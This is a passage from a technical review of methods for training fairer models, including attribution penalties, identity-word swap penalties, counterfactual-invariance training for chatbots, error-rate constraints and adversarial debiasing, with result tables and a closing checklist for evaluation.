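Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, and the mask $m$ is 1 for features that the model should ignore and 0 for the rest. Because $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication, $\xi$ moves only the masked features, by at most $\varepsilon$. If the slope stays below $\delta$ throughout the region, such a move changes the output by at most $\delta\varepsilon$.

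This can fix the earlier example of a steep step between two groups, where the slope was 0.0009 at $a = 0$ but 5 at the midpoint, $a = 0.5$. If the region includes the midpoint, the penalty applies to the slope of 5, and training can lower it only by making the step less steep. If the region extends only $\varepsilon = 0.1$ from $a = 0$, the largest slope in it is 0.007, and the penalty misses the step almost as badly as before. For a two-valued column, the region therefore has to span the distance between the groups.

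Finding the maximum exactly is infeasible for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it in three ways. Rand-R4 samples random points in the region and keeps the worst, while Adv-R4 searches step by step for a bad point. Both can miss the worst point in the region. Cert-R4 computes lower and upper limits for every number in the network, layer by layer, which gives a bound on the maximum that is never too low but often much too high.

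The published formulas for these versions measure how much the gradient changes within the region, whereas the main objective measures how large it is. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so these formulas would not penalise it, however heavily it used the masked feature. Anyone adopting the method for fairness should check that the code also penalises the gradient's size, as in the description of Rand-R4 for text.

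The table gives accuracy, in percent, on the worst-performing group of test examples. The "Output and gradient" column shows results for a method from Heo, Piratla and colleagues' *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. The method limits how far the output moves when the masked features change, and also applies an ordinary gradient penalty.

| Data and misleading feature | No penalty | Gradient | Output and gradient | Rand-R4 | Adv-R4 | Cert-R4 |
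|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, grey patch | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Skin images, planted patch | 48.4 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| Film reviews, planted word | 0.1 | 64.7 | not tested | 74.0 | 83.0 | not tested |
| Skin lesions, real patches | 51.7 | 63.0 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 66.7 | 71.5 |
| Plants, background | 52.5 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 66.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

Every version of R4 beat the ordinary gradient penalty on every dataset, but no version was always best, and some results varied widely between runs. Rand-R4 had a standard deviation of 29 points on the plant dataset. On a sixth dataset, of ImageNet photographs, Adv-R4 scored 68.5 on a measure of how much the network relied on the relevant parts of the picture, compared with 51.6 for the gradient penalty.

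None of these datasets has a protected feature. The film reviews come closest because their misleading feature is a known word. Ghitu and colleagues put "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. But removing a planted word's influence is easier than treating groups fairly when the rest of the text contains proxies for group membership. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, citing work by Li and colleagues in which models that stopped using one shortcut relied more heavily on others.

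The interval calculations in Cert-R4 require at most four times as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass, much less than the thirtyfold slowdown that Liu and Avci reported. But Ghitu and colleagues ran Cert-R4 only on small networks. Its accuracy fell quickly when they changed the number of layers, and its bounds become too loose to be useful in large networks. Only Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 have results on BERT.

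Two of their side experiments matter for fairness penalties. In one, they corrupted the masks and found that enlarging them did the most harm, while shrinking them did very little. If the same is true of word lists, a short list is safer than one that includes useful words. In the other, they trained with fewer and fewer masks. On the digits, methods that used weight decay, a general penalty on large weights, did about equally well however few masks they had, so much of their apparent success may have come from weight decay. Cert-R4 used no weight decay on this task and failed only when it had no masks, so its improvement did depend on the masks.

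A steadier attribution score isn't necessarily more accurate. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) criticises the usual tests of steadiness for largely ignoring whether the model's output changed. If a small edit to the input changes the prediction, a faithful score should often change too.

### Requiring the same output after a swap

Garg and colleagues avoid attributions by swapping the identity words in a comment and penalising the difference in output:

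$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_x \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \sum_x \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big|\,g(x) - g(x')\,\big|$$

Here $x'$ is the comment after a random swap, and $g$ is the classifier's score before conversion to a probability. Using this score keeps the penalty strong on confident predictions.

They trained a small convolutional network on Wikipedia comments, using 35 identity words for the swaps and keeping 12 others for testing. The swap gaps below are the average changes in predicted toxicity when identity words are swapped in short, harmless comments from another forum. The other columns give the average differences between identity words in both the share of harmless comments the classifier passes and the share of toxic comments it catches.

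| Training | Swap gap, training words | Swap gap, held-out words | Gap in harmless passed | Gap in toxic caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Added swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| One placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Swap penalty, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Swap penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
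| Swap penalty, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the effect of swapping the training words without lowering the overall AUC, which was between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. It barely helped with words that were not used in training. A strong penalty also made the classifier catch toxic comments less evenly, while the weakest penalty improved all four measures a little.

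The model with $\lambda = 5$ missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model had caught. Garg and colleagues judged that the identity word mattered in 27 of these, which would be less toxic if they were about another group. They tried to protect such comments by applying the penalty only to harmless ones. This failed because training had moved the embeddings of the identity words close together, so the model could hardly tell the words apart in toxic comments either.

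A swap penalty needs a list of words but no information about who wrote each comment. In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022) stress that the result depends heavily on the list's quality and completeness, and they use word embeddings to extend it. The replacements must also make sense in context. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) uses a language model to choose among candidates, so that "young researcher" becomes "senior researcher" rather than "geezer researcher".

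The penalty covers a proxy only if the swap changes it, so it can miss words like "church" and "temple". With tabular data, a developer can compare similar people instead. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) links similar people in a graph and tests whether predictions stay stable when race and gender change. On COMPAS, its penalty made predictions more stable than an older graph-based penalty did at most penalty strengths. On Adult, the older penalty sometimes made predictions more stable but also made them worse.

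### Swaps when the output is free text

A chatbot's replies to two people can differ in wording and still be equally good, so penalizing every difference in wording would be too strict. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) compare the replies' scores from a reward model, which rates how good a reply is. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer.

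Reward scores for different prompts have no common scale, and the reward model they used gave *identical* replies higher scores when the prompt named a white or male person. They therefore score both sets of replies under the same prompt. If $y$ is a reply to prompt $x$, $y'$ a reply to the swapped prompt, and $\tau$ a rule that changes the group words back, training reduces

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x, \tau(y'))]\big)^2$$

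and the corresponding term for the swapped prompt. Any bonus that the reward model attaches to $x$ itself cancels out.

Demir and colleagues tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model. Ordinary training for helpfulness increased bias, and three language models acting as judges rated their best method highest for even-handedness. But every method they tried only slowed the growth of bias, and none restored the even-handedness of the starting model.

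They also tried requiring the same next-word probabilities for both prompts. This worked well on benchmarks with fixed answers but noticeably worse on open-ended replies, so a developer who checks only yes-or-no decisions could miss the remaining bias. Matching average rewards can also miss bias, because a thorough but condescending reply might score the same as a thin but respectful one.

### Constraining error rates directly

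When developers know everyone's group and true outcome, they can train on the error rates themselves. Lokhande, Akash and colleagues (2020), in *FairALM*, add the gap between two groups' error rates to the loss, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that changes during training:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\mu_0 - \mu_1)$$

$\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the groups' error rates, and $\eta$ sets the step size. While group 0 has the higher error rate, $\lambda$ keeps rising and that group's errors are penalized more heavily; if group 1 has the higher rate, $\lambda$ falls. Because an error count jumps when a decision flips, the program uses a smooth, differentiable approximation.

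This constraint depends only on the resulting errors, so it covers proxies without anyone having to identify them. It can also change attributions as a by-product. In one example, an ordinary network recognised people using a microwave mainly from the area around the face, while the constrained network focused on the utensils and the microwave.

A constraint on group averages does not limit how much an individual's prediction changes when their group changes. In the earlier linear example, the model $\hat{y} = 1.8x$ passes the swap test perfectly but leaves a gap of 2.88 between the groups' average predictions. The model $\hat{y} = x - 0.8a$ has no gap, but switching someone's group from −1 to +1 lowers their prediction by 1.6. Developers therefore need to decide whether the gap between groups or the effect of switching someone's group matters before they choose a constraint.

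### Training against an adversary

An adversarial method tries to remove information about the group from a network's internal representation. Raff and Sylvester (2018), in *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination*, split a network into a shared trunk and two branches, one that predicts the outcome and one that guesses the protected attribute. The guessing branch learns normally, but its gradient changes sign before it reaches the trunk. The trunk's weights $\theta$ therefore follow

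$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{outcome}} - \lambda \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}\big)$$

and move towards a representation from which the outcome is easy to predict and the group is hard to guess. Simply rewarding wrong guesses would not work, because the network could learn to identify the group perfectly and then report the opposite.

On the Adult dataset, this reduced the gap in average predictions from 0.075 to 0.000 and raised accuracy from 70.2% to 75.4%. Everyone's prediction also exactly matched those of the most similar people. The model most likely got these results by predicting a low income for nearly everyone, which is right for about three-quarters of the people in the dataset. Raff and Sylvester chose the training epoch with the smallest gap and used accuracy only to break ties, a rule that favours such models.

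Their experiment on a diabetes dataset is more informative. Protecting race alone reduced the racial gap from 0.042 to 0.002 but increased the gender gap from 0.046 to 0.071. Protecting gender alone did the reverse. Protecting both brought each gap down to about 0.003, and accuracy fell from 62.9% to 59.8%.

In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) apply gradient reversal to a tabular foundation model, which reads labelled rows from a new table and predicts the remaining labels without further training. They pretrained their model, FairTFM, on 300,000 synthetic tables and treated a random column of each as the protected attribute. A bank using it would only have to mark the gender column in its labelled examples and wouldn't need to know the gender of the applicants it is judging.

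The table gives averages over 120 tasks from American census surveys. The equalised odds gap is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, no fairness training | 77.0% | 0.801 | 0.121 | 0.145 |
| XGBoost, no fairness training | 74.4% | 0.760 | 0.116 | 0.144 |
| FairPFN, trained for causal fairness | 69.0% | 0.695 | 0.043 | 0.078 |
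| FairTFM, $\lambda = 0.7$ | 72.9% | 0.754 | 0.077 | 0.098 |
| FairTFM, $\lambda = 25$ | 68.8% | 0.731 | 0.059 | 0.072 |

TabPFNv2.5 is a stronger model to begin with, so part of the accuracy difference is unrelated to fairness. Kenfack and colleagues also trained a version of their own network without the adversary. On ten of the tasks, it reached about the same accuracy as FairTFM with $\lambda = 0.7$ but had larger gaps.

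There is good evidence that the adversary reduces how much proxies reveal about the protected attribute in the network's representation. The test used a separate classifier to predict the attribute from the representation of people whose group the network had not seen. The classifier's AUC was 0.746 without the adversary and 0.542 with $\lambda = 25$; guessing gives 0.5. Still, the information may remain even if a classifier can't recover it.

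The adversary also predicts the group without using the true outcome, so training against it favours demographic parity rather than equalised odds. This may be one reason why constraining error rates worked better for equalised odds when age was the protected attribute. On 12 tasks from other sources, however, constrained training cut XGBoost's AUC from 0.803 to about 0.70, while FairTFM with $\lambda = 0.7$ kept an AUC of 0.803.

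### Combining methods

A developer can combine these methods. Besides the combinations with data augmentation described earlier, Wang and colleagues paired the penalty on gradient times input with two ways of balancing the training data. Across both sets of experiments, all 12 combinations had lower individual unfairness than either method alone. For race, individual unfairness was 4.50 with only the number of comments about each group balanced, 2.16 with the L2 penalty added and 0.012 with the L1 penalty added instead.

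As with the earlier combinations, the values closest to zero are hard to interpret without accuracy figures. The medical-image study that added an attribution term to equalised odds penalties also favoured the combination, although it tried more settings for it.

Combining these methods makes sense in principle because they cover different failures. A swap penalty compares the model's outputs when one real word replaces another, a gradient penalty limits how sharply the output changes near those words, and a constraint on error rates covers proxies that both penalties miss.

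### A checking procedure

These results suggest five checks for a model trained with an attribution penalty:

1. **Tune on fairness and accuracy together.** Choose the penalty strength using the fairness measure that matters for the application, and set a minimum accuracy or AUC so that a model with the same answer for everyone can't win.
2. **Swap the group terms.** Run the model on real inputs before and after each swap, and include some words that the penalty did not cover. Leave out or separately examine inputs where the group ought to affect the answer.
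3. **Measure each group's error rates on fresh data.** Use data that played no part in choosing the penalty strength, and enough of it. If a tenth of comments are toxic, estimating one group's false negative rate to within about 5 percentage points can take 4,000 comments about that group.
4. **Inspect the model with a different score.** After a penalty on attention, for example, use occlusion.
5. **Repeat the training with a penalty on random features.** Use the matched control described earlier. The weight-decay results on the digits are a further reason to suspect that general smoothing produces some of the benefit.
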